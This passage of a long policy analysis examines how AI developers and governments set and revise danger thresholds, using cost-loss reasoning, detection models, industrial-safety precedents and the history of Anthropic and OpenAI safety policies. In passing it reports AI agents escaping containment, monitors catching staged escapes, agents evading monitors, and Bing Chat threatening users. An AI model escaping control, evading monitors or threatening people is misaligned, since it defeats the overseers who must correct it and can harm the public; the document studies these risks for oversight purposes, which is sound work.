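chance of detection = 1 − e^(−kx)

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one a quarter as sensitive as the other. Danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per period, and the threshold is 5. When testers detect the crossing, they do so half a period late on average with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 periods late with the less sensitive ones. Even the less sensitive tests miss the crossing altogether less than 10 percent of the time, because they cover the whole scale evenly.

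Uneven test coverage is a much bigger problem. If the developer has few tests above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10 percent with the stronger tests and 40 percent with the weaker ones. If the threshold itself is in the thinly tested region, both sets miss it more than 80 percent of the time. This is a formal version of the ceiling problem in AISI's hacking tasks.

By the same formula, a test that is a quarter as sensitive needs a safety buffer four times as wide. For a 90 percent chance that an alarm comes before models reach the danger level, the alert threshold must be about 2.3/k units below that level, which is 1.2 units when k is 2 and 4.6 units when k is 0.5. This buffer is in addition to the margin for preparing safeguards.

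Bova and colleagues also simulate how a developer might spend a limited testing budget. If it tests only close to the current frontier, it falls further behind the true level of danger over time. If it tests only for the threshold, it cannot see the trend and may be unprepared when the alarm comes. They recommend dividing the budget between the two kinds of test. A developer that starts late has to spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of early detection, and knows less about where to aim its tests.

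Competition makes this worse in the model. When a company invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back, its estimates stay accurate for a while, which may persuade people that the danger is well understood. The estimates then suddenly fall behind, just past the threshold. Staff with a deadline may also dismiss an early alarm as a false positive and spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

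The model's main limitation is that it contains no false alarms. More testing can therefore only help in the model, so a developer can use it to learn how to avoid late alarms but not to decide how many false ones to accept in return. Its numbers are also illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations, so nobody can yet use the formula to calculate how late a real company's alarm would be.

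### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice, but their tools work more slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report deliberately recommends no policy, but they say it is meant to help institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, which is close to what the cost-loss rule requires.

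Entrenchment raises the threshold for acting because it raises C. When L is 100, a precaution that costs 1 unit a year and expires after one year has a threshold of 1 percent. If the precaution is a law that cannot be repealed for ten years, C is 10 and the threshold rises to 10 percent. An expiry date therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

Waiting can be risky for a government because legislation takes time. An opinion piece in Transformer describes a scenario in which lawmakers wait until a model crosses a tripwire and then take another 24 months to pass a law. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 34-fold in that time (2^(24/4.7)). Even at the earlier, slower rate, it would grow eightfold.

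### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Opponents argued that nobody had observed the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The dispute was partly about how much evidence a government should need before it acts, and two groups of researchers have since set out the main positions.

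In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. They want research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people could already do with other tools. They also propose a blueprint that would match candidate policies to conditions that might arise, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm.

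The blueprint is close to an if-then commitment for governments, as the Transformer piece observes. A capability could trigger it, so no one would have to wait for a catastrophe.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence favours inaction. The available evidence is biased, it argues, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. The paper adds that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for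 decades.

In the earlier example, suppose a developer discloses only half of its alarms. An outsider who hears of no alarm should then put the chance of danger at about 1.2 percent instead of 0.2 percent, which removes most of the reassurance the tests could have given. With C/L at 1 percent, the outsider should want precautions even when no alarm has become public.

Casper and colleagues' best argument is that limited evidence, though it may be a good reason to postpone a ban, is a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. This argument does not depend on anybody's motives. It relies on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They list 15 process measures and respond to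 the objection that these would burden companies by noting that the leading developers have already promised the most demanding ones. They respond to the worry that disclosure would lead to stricter rules by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

In the cost-loss example, a developer without a test should take the $1 billion precaution against a $100 billion loss for every model. Acting only when a test raises an alarm reduces the expected cost to $316 million per model. The evidence is therefore worth up to $684 million per model, far more than registration or an incident report is likely to cost.

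Bommasani and colleagues could best reply that their high bar applies to highly committal policy, not to such measures. Errors in highly committal policy are expensive and hard to undo, and a rule aimed at the wrong risk could impose costs without preventing any harm. Their later article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), makes this clearer. It argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that when experts disagree, policymakers should look for ways to produce evidence faster.

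The two groups now nearly agree on measures that mainly produce information. They differ more over costly restrictions, and over how much to trust a call for further study. Casper and colleagues find the 2024 milestones so vague that existing reports arguably already meet them, and this vagueness would let an opponent of regulation ask for more evidence indefinitely. They also criticise five of the 17 people who wrote the article for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect. A note added in October 2024 says that several have unlisted affiliations but doesn't name the companies. Such ties are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The Transformer piece proposes a fairer test, asking anyone who calls for evidence-based policy to name the evidence that would be enough.

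### When people disagree about the numbers

The prior is the most disputed input to the calculation. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. Narayanan also contributed to both articles by Bommasani and colleagues.

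People with very different priors sometimes reach the same decision. The table gives the chance of danger after each test result for three such people.

| Prior | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |

With C/L at 1 percent, all three should act on an alarm, although their priors differ by a factor of 100. With C/L at one third, only the most worried should. Precautions with a low C/L are therefore easier to agree on than those with a high one. After a clean result, the three would disagree at 1 percent, because the most worried person would still want to act.

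Any decision about a precaution implies a probability, even if nobody estimates one. A company that declines a $1 billion precaution against a $100 billion loss is acting as if the probability were below 1 percent, or as if the precaution would not work. Working out the implied probability narrows a vague dispute about caution to whether 1 percent is too high, though it cannot show who is right. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* suggests that policymakers could support serious attempts at scientific consensus, including consensus about what remains uncertain. An agreed range of probabilities would often be enough to decide, as the table shows.

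The tests' error rates are hardly better known than the prior. To measure how often a test catches dangerous models, researchers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous, and no such collection exists for biological weapons. A real developer could not claim figures as precise as the 90 and 10 percent in the example.

The loss, L, is uncertain because the catastrophe has never happened, and the cost, C, is uncertain because companies have published few figures on what their safeguards cost. Both also differ from one party to another. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasts, explains that a forecast's value depends on the user's cost-loss ratio, so one user may benefit from acting on a warning that is worthless to another.

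With AI, the developer and the public have different stakes in the same alarm. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $1 billion and prevent a $100 billion loss, of which the developer would bear $2 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The ratio of cost to loss is 1 percent for society but 50 percent for the developer. After an alarm that puts the danger at 15.5 percent, society should want the precaution, but the developer should refuse it if it considers only its own money. The alarm would justify the precaution on those terms only if the developer expected to bear more than about 6.4 percent of the loss.

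The developer's losses can also differ from society's. If a delay sends customers to a rival, the developer loses revenue that the rival gains, so society loses less than the developer does. But if the delay deprives millions of people of a useful tool, society may lose more. A developer's complaint that a precaution is too expensive is therefore poor evidence of whether C is high or low.

Even when the figures are agreed, adding up costs and losses doesn't account for who suffers them. Koessler and colleagues explain that limits on risk are based mostly on the principle of utility, which concerns total harm and benefit, and that other principles can justify stricter limits. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, have to meet tighter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Some standards accept a risk only if the people exposed to it have consented. Most victims of an AI-assisted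 attack would have had no say in whether the developer released the model, so a regulator could reasonably require precautions for their sake at a probability below C/L.

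## How do other safety-critical fields combine early signs with incident records?

The cost-loss rule needs probabilities that AI developers mostly lack. Older fields can estimate theirs from decades of accidents, near misses and false alarms. Most use early signs and incident records together, and their history also shows how each kind of evidence can mislead.

### A good injury record at a dangerous refinery

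On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Warning signs had been present for several years, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

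BP's executives had mainly watched the injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. But incidents in which material escaped from pipes and vessels rose 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP's senior executives considered intervening further at the refinery but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

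Most recordable injuries come from slips, falls and similar mishaps, which have little to do with corroded pipes or faulty gauges. BP's version of the rate also counted a death the same as any other injury. At a site with 2,600 full-time workers, a sprained back and a death would each raise the rate by about 0.04, so the rate would not change if there were two more deaths and two fewer sprains.

The injury rate recorded confirmed incidents, but the wrong kind. BP also had better evidence, in both early signs and incident records. The early signs included a fall in the share of safety tasks closed on time, from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, after the refinery dropped that measure from its bonus formula. Two months before the explosion, consultants who surveyed the workforce reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." Eight days before, the refinery warned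 in its own business plan that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

The incident record supported the same conclusion. The same vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the refinery investigated only two of them as safety incidents. (The summary of the CSB report says it investigated none.) In more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. The gauge could not measure how far the liquid had risen above its range, just as a capability test cannot measure how far a model's ability exceeds the hardest tasks in the test.

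At the CSB's urging, BP commissioned an outside review of its five American refineries from the Baker Panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel concluded that falling injury rates had given BP a "false sense of confidence" (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP had tracked some relevant measures but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. Its reporting system probably failed to capture many near misses, and it combined figures from different sites before they reached senior managers, who therefore no longer saw each refinery separately. The panel added that other companies also relied on injury rates. The federal workplace regulator similarly concentrated its inspections on sites with many injuries.

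According to the CSB, BP tracked the number of leaks but did not manage it. More data would not have been enough, because nobody had decided in advance how large a rise would require executives to step in. They could therefore disregard the rise when a more familiar number looked good.

### Four tiers, from explosions to routine discipline

After Texas City, the CSB asked the main refinery workers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to write a standard for measuring this kind of danger. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts the evidence into four tiers. The examples below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide by CCPS, an industry-backed safety centre. The guide follows the standard's second edition.

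| Tier | What it records | Examples | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of greater consequence | A death or lost-time injury; a fire costing at least $100,000; a petrol leak of at least 1,000 kg within an hour | Public |
| 2 | Releases of lesser consequence | A recordable injury; a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000; a petrol leak of 100 to 1,000 kg within an hour | Public |
| 3 | Near misses and challenges to protective systems | A relief valve that opens safely during an upset | The site |
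| 4 | Operating discipline and management | Results of audits, management reviews and field observations | The site |

A small leak is both an incident and an early sign of a larger one. CCPS therefore describes Tier 2 as a leading indicator for Tier 1. The standard also weights events by severity, which corrects the flaw in BP's injury rate. In the safety category, an injury that needs more than first aid scores one point, an employee's death scores nine, and multiple deaths score 27.

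The thresholds can still miss slow leaks. Ten barrels of petrol leaking within an hour is a Tier 1 event, but the same amount leaking steadily over two weeks is in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, although a company may record it in Tier 3. The AI incident laws have similar trouble with slow events.

Near-miss counts are also hard to use as automatic triggers. CCPS treats a rise in near misses as a warning, but adds that a rise soon after a company starts a reporting programme is often a good sign, because staff have begun to notice and report problems. If a developer promised to pause after its twentieth near miss of the year, its staff would have a reason not to report the twentieth. Aviation separates reporting from punishment to avoid this. Wei and Heim explain that the US aviation regulator handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can keep reporters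 anonymous.

The public sees only Tiers 1 and 2 of the pyramid, which record releases that have already happened. Tier 3 and 4 figures are hard to compare because companies define their own measures, but without them outsiders lose the earliest evidence. A narrow group also drafted the standard. According to API's own slides, the three labour members of the drafting committee withdrew in August 2009. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) accepted the standard as an adequate alternative to what the board had wanted, but noted that no community leaders, regulators or environmental groups had helped draft it.

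Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the board lists the tracking of safety indicators among the significant advances since 2005. This judgement about practice does not establish that the indicators have prevented explosions.

### How nuclear regulators put a number on a near miss

The tiers rank events by what happened, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considers how close each event came to something worse. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, estimates the probability that a fault or upset at a reactor would have gone on to damage the core. An event that adds at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage counts as a precursor, and one that adds at least a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a significant precursor.

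For a fault that went unnoticed for some time, the calculation compares the plant with and without the fault over that period:

added risk = chance of core damage with the fault − chance without it

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three eighths of an inch thick held back the coolant. Nothing had burst and nobody was hurt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the added chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, among the highest figures in the history of its accident precursor programme.

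The Commission's model has many branches, but two invented inputs show how such a figure can arise. Suppose the weakened lid had a 20 percent chance of bursting within the year, and the emergency cooling had a 3 percent chance of failing if it did. In a sound plant, suppose the chance of a similar burst is one in 10,000. Then:

added risk = (0.20 × 0.03) − (0.0001 × 0.03) ≈ 0.006

With such figures, analysts can estimate the risk of disaster from a record that contains none. If a fleet of reactors runs for 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, the earlier rule for clean records implies that the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. But if the record also includes one precursor with a 0.006 probability of leading to core damage and 40 with a probability of 0.0001 each, these add up to 0.01, which suggests a rate of about one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The earlier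 example of AI near misses assumed a fixed ratio of 20 near misses to one catastrophe, whereas precursor analysis estimates the probability for each event separately.

The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, however. If the chance of the lid bursting were 2 percent instead of 20, the result would be a tenth as large, and the total leaves out any accident that nobody has modelled. The analysis is also slow. The Commission took more than two years to publish its figure for Davis-Besse, so the figure could inform later rules but not the decision to keep the plant running.

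That decision came before anyone found the cavity. In 2001, inspectors had discovered cracks in similar parts at other reactors. This early sign was sound, and the Commission's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. But they then let it run until mid-February, and the Commission's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner financial harm.

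### One case is enough to report, but not to vaccinate a country

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing even one case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO.

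*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls the WHO list the clearest precedent for AI triggers that apply before downstream harm is confirmed. It favors acting early when the time to intervene is short, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and no one can see both the danger and the resulting harm. A single smallpox case is a confirmed incident that also serves as a leading indicator of harm to other people. The trigger can be very sensitive because it only requires a notification, which is a light burden.

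A far more expensive response followed a single cluster of cases in 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that scientists thought might resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Laboratories confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the campaign because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the number of extra cases at about one per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

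In March, though, officials could not rule out a pandemic like that of 1918, and manufacturers needed months to produce vaccine. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which the government commissioned to draw lessons from the episode, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised how officials made their decision more than the choice to act. Officials committed themselves to more than they needed to at the time, and did not set out their uncertainties in a way that prepared them to reconsider. They had to decide in March whether to make the vaccine, but they could have stockpiled doses and decided later whether to inject them.

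By autumn there was new evidence. The Southern Hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak of the virus. To see what that might have been worth, suppose officials had begun with a 10 percent chance of a pandemic, and that a real one would have had a 95 percent chance of showing itself by September. Silence would then have reduced the chance to:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6 percent

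These inputs are invented, but any similar ones would have favoured keeping the vaccine in storage. In March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee, had pressed to know what evidence would justify moving from stockpiling to vaccination. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Neustadt and the historian Ernest May turned "Alexander's question" into a general test for decision-makers, who ask themselves what new facts, arriving by when, would change their minds.

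An if-then commitment specifies when to start a precaution, but often not when to stop it. Anthropic postponed a training run and OpenAI restricted internet access without first publishing a test for ending either precaution. Without such a test, a developer may keep a useless precaution or drop a useful one when it becomes inconvenient.

### Do false alarms cost lives?

False alarms are worth tolerating as long as people keep responding to warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether they do, using data on tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. It estimated whether otherwise similar tornadoes did more harm in areas with a higher recent false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows.

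An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The result held for ratios measured over different areas and periods.

The effect can remove a larger share of a warning's benefit than these percentages suggest. Suppose a group of tornadoes would kill 100 people without warnings and 60 with them. If distrust raises those 60 deaths by 20 percent, to 72, the warnings save 28 people instead of 40, or 30 percent fewer. A forecaster who applies the cost-loss rule to each warning separately will miss this loss, because each false alarm also makes the next true alarm less effective.

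Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from false alarms was about equal to the benefit of longer lead times. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by trading more false alarms for fewer missed tornadoes, or the reverse, and that only better forecasts would help.

The study is observational, so areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture, and it measured casualties rather than whether people took shelter. Its subjects were also members of the public who chose for themselves whether to respond. Even when a system stops a training run automatically, the people who set its threshold can lose patience with false alarms. For AI, the effect is most likely where a person has to act on an alert, or where a government asks millions of people to take a burdensome precaution.

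### Pairing a measure of danger with a measure of protection

In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the UK's Health and Safety Executive recommends checking each important safeguard in two ways, an approach it calls dual assurance. A leading indicator, such as the share of alarm tests completed on time, shows whether staff are maintaining the safeguard. A lagging indicator, such as the number of times a tank overfilled, shows whether the safeguard has failed. If the tests are on schedule but tanks keep overfilling, the tests are probably checking the wrong thing.

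In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea of paired measures to AI. Key risk indicators track sources of danger, such as a model's abilities, and key control indicators track how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach a threshold too. The developer sets both thresholds so that the remaining risk stays within a limit it has chosen in advance.

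For agents that might leave a closed environment, the risk indicator could be a score on a hacking test, and the control indicator could be the share of staged escapes that the company's monitors catch. Suppose the commitment says that the company may train a model able to complete 20-hour hacking tasks only if its monitors catch at least 95 percent of escapes. To show that catch rate with 95 percent confidence, the monitors would have to catch 59 staged escapes in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). The single escape that OpenAI's monitors caught in September 2026 is far too little evidence to show it.

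The pair can also distinguish situations that a capability score alone can't. A capable model behind strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker model behind poor ones. No monitors covered OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test, so a paired commitment would have stopped it even if the model's score was in dispute.

A separate control indicator should measure how quickly staff respond, which was the weak point in September. A developer could stage escapes without telling the staff on duty and record how long they take to stop each one. But the staged escapes would have to resemble what a real agent might do.

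### Triggering on a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for continuous harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. The trigger is an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. They borrow the idea from finance, where the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

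Under one proposal, developers would first agree on categories of harm, as banks had to do before regulators could compare their losses. They would then measure each category continuously, instead of publishing an occasional study. Finally, they would define what counts as crossing a limit, such as a spike above the baseline or a sustained rise over a fixed period.

The first step is still missing because OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things. OpenAI's estimate counts users with mental health risk factors, while Anthropic's counts conversations that could seriously undermine a user's judgement. Anthropic found fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations among 1.5 million, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Because the two measures only partly overlap, nobody can add them together or tell which company has the larger problem.

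Setting the limit is a statistical problem that depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a developer records cases each month and will accept about one false alarm every ten years. If cases occur independently, the limits would be:

| Normal cases per month | Alarm at | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | About 450 | About 12 percent |
| 4 | 10 | 150 percent |

If the true rate doubles from 400 to 800, the alarm will fire in the first month. If it doubles from 4 to 8, the alarm has only a 28 percent chance of firing in any given month and takes three or four months on average. Tolerance-based monitoring therefore suits harms that appear in many conversations, but it is a poor way to detect a change in the rate of break-ins by AI agents, because a company may see only a few a year.

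A raw count of events would also rise with use. The oil industry therefore reports events per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 people work in a year. AI developers could use hours of agent activity, though an agent-hour in 2026 may involve far more actions, and riskier ones, than one in 2025.

### Where the analogies fail

The most obvious difference is that AI has a shorter incident record. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that too few AI incidents are on record to provide reliable baselines, and expect that developers will have to pool their figures. Petrol companies can use an agreed measure such as 1,000 kg, but the unit for counting AI incidents is unsettled, since Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

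AI systems also change too fast for old records to stay relevant. An engineer can learn about a pump in use today from a similar one that failed in 1995. But if the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about sixfold in a year, so last year's incidents came from much weaker systems. A developer that resets its baseline with each new model has almost no data to start from. If it keeps the old baseline, it may mistake a change in the model for a change in the danger, or miss a new danger because old models dominate the average.

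AI safety has no agreed accident model, and this is the hardest gap to fill. Nuclear engineers can list the systems that must fail before a core melts and estimate how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list for the path from an agent's escape to a catastrophe. Suppose three more safeguards would have to fail after an escape. If one assessor gives each a 1 percent chance of failing and another gives each 30 percent, their estimates of catastrophe are one in a million and 2.7 percent, which differ by a factor of 27,000. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an agent that has learned to evade one monitor may evade others built in the same way. Unlike corrosion in a reactor's lid, an agent or a human attacker may also deliberately target the weakest safeguard.

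A precursor analysis for AI could still be useful without a credible final number. Two assessors who write down each step may find that they disagree about only one, such as whether staff would notice a second escape in time, and the developer can then test that step. Until there are better models, an "always notify" list has the advantage of needing less information than the other methods, because a developer can report stolen model weights without a baseline, a probability or an estimate of what the thief will do. Its weakness is that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of.

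## How are thresholds revised, and who should decide?

AI developers set their first thresholds without the long accident records that older industries have, so some of those thresholds were bound to be wrong, and developers need to be able to correct them. But a developer that can change a threshold whenever it likes can also escape a commitment just as it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their policies several times, and critics say the companies tend to change thresholds when a model reaches them.

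### From a promise to pause to a promise with conditions

The table lists the main revisions since 2023.

| Date | Company | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promised to pause whenever its models got ahead of its safeguards | First version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Allowed release only at "medium" risk or below after safeguards, and further development only at "high" or below | First version |
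| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replaced preset tests and a sixfold buffer with an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold | More flexible, harder to check |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Cut four risk levels to two, moved persuasion to other policies, and added a clause on competitors | Mostly looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stopped requiring its third-level security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Looser |
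| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the general promise to pause (version 3.0) and built the policy around regular risk reports | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced a broader framework | Unknown until the text appears |

Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its current policy still contains the two promises to delay described earlier, which depend on how far ahead Anthropic is or how safe its rivals are. Version 3.4, in July, was the fifth version in less than five months.

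OpenAI has changed its safety practices faster than its written framework. Constantin reported on 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI planned to rewrite the framework, but two weeks later the company still judged Astra by the existing one. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November, so outsiders could not tell whether it would require the company to keep newer practices such as safety cases and staged reviews.

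### Does it help to pause alone?

The companies have reasonable grounds for some of these changes. The first thresholds were guesses about models that nobody had built, and tests gave less clear answers than the companies expected when they wrote the first policies. If a policy requires a pause after every ambiguous result, it will stop many harmless models, or staff will learn to read the results favourably.

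The argument that a lone pause may not help is harder to judge because it depends on what rivals do next. Suppose three companies have yearly chances of causing a catastrophe of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 percent, or about 3 percent together. If the most careful company stops, it removes its own 0.5 percent, but its customers and staff may move to the other two and speed up their work. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the others' combined risk by more than a fifth, from 2.5 percent to over 3 percent. These figures are invented, but a company that relies on the argument should be able to explain why it expects an effect of that size.

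Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued that one company's responsible practices attract staff and customers until its rivals adopt them too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". If rivals also copied a pause, Anthropic would not be pausing alone for long. So far, companies have copied less demanding steps. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, and Microsoft followed OpenAI in publishing a measure of its training progress, but neither step made a company lose months of work.

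Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would change its mind.

### The clause on competitors

OpenAI wrote a similar concern into its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

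The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because it lets outsiders see that a threshold has changed. The condition on overall risk is weaker than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one may add little to total risk. A developer could then cut its safeguards substantially and still satisfy the condition.

Small increases in risk also compound. If companies take turns adjusting their thresholds, and each accepts 10 percent more risk than the one before, ten adjustments will raise the risk about 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A company could prevent this drift by comparing every adjustment with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in the year it wrote the policy, rather than with its competitors' latest adjustments.

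### What would the company have promised earlier?

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been sensible, because a skilled and trusted employee is very hard to stop, but its timing is some evidence for the critics' view that thresholds move when models reach them.

Astra is a counterexample, because OpenAI kept its definition of "Critical" and declared that the model met it, even though this meant more safeguards and a slower release. Anthropic also declared that it had met its automated-research threshold shortly before it sold shares to the public, when it had reason to avoid awkward news.

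A stricter test is whether a company now meets a retroactive if-then commitment, meaning the promise a careful person would have made some years ago, before the models existed and before anyone's income depended on the answer. Applying this test to Anthropic and OpenAI requires less guesswork, because both published their promises in 2023.

Under OpenAI's 2023 text, the company could have released Astra only if safeguards had brought its risk down two levels, from "critical" to "medium". Astra's safeguards might have done this, but OpenAI would have had to argue that they had. The 2025 text requires only that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

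The July breach is a clearer case. In 2023, OpenAI scored every frontier model in four categories, including autonomy. By July 2026, "Long-range Autonomy" was only a research category, which could not trigger the main commitments. The 2023 definitions might not have caught the breach either, but OpenAI would have had to score the research model for autonomy.

Anthropic's first policy required it to pause if its models became able to automate research before it had matching safeguards. By the time its models met the automated-research threshold in November 2026, the policy no longer contained that general requirement. Anthropic postponed its next training run that month, but the policy did not require it to.

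Old promises can also be wrong. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of harm. A promise written that year might have stopped every model since. Where no written record survives, people can imagine whichever past promise suits their argument. An old threshold therefore should not bind a company forever, but a company that crosses one should be able to explain what it has learned since setting it.

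### How to tell learning from retreat

A company might revise a threshold to correct it or to retreat from a commitment. The new wording can be the same in either case, so the best evidence of which happened is how the company made the change. The company is more believable if it gives its reasons before it knows which model will benefit. It could say in advance what finding would lead it to raise or lower a threshold, which is "Alexander's question" applied to the threshold itself.

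Stricter rules could also apply immediately, while looser ones apply only after a waiting period. With a 90-day wait, Anthropic would have had to launch Opus 4 under the older security standard or delay the launch, and OpenAI could not have loosened its definition of "Critical" during the 25 days between its first announcement about Astra and the model's designation.

Revisions in both directions are another good sign. If the first thresholds were honest guesses, each as likely to be too strict as too loose, six loosenings in a row would have about a 1.6 percent chance (0.5⁶). But some early thresholds were deliberately cautious, including the one Anthropic's testers used for Claude 3. If four in five were too strict, the same run would have a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶). A record of only loosening is therefore more suspicious if the company never said its first thresholds were cautious.

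In revisions since 2023, companies have loosened mainly their rules on when they must stop and tightened their rules on what they must disclose. They may have learned that fixed stopping rules work badly and disclosure works well, or they may simply prefer duties that do not delay a product. The direction of the changes does not show which explanation is right.

An outside reviewer with access to the evidence can check whether a stated reason is true. METR did this in its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A reader who saw only Anthropic's conclusion would not have known that the decision was close.

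So far, the law requires companies to explain a revision only after they have decided on it. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU's code of practice, companies should record how and why they updated their frameworks. These rules make silent changes harder, but a company can still revise a threshold on the day it needs to.

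### Who should hold the trigger?

Four kinds of organisation could decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

| Who decides | What they can see | Power to stop a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything, including forecasts and unreleased models | Full | It pays for the delay but bears only part of the harm |
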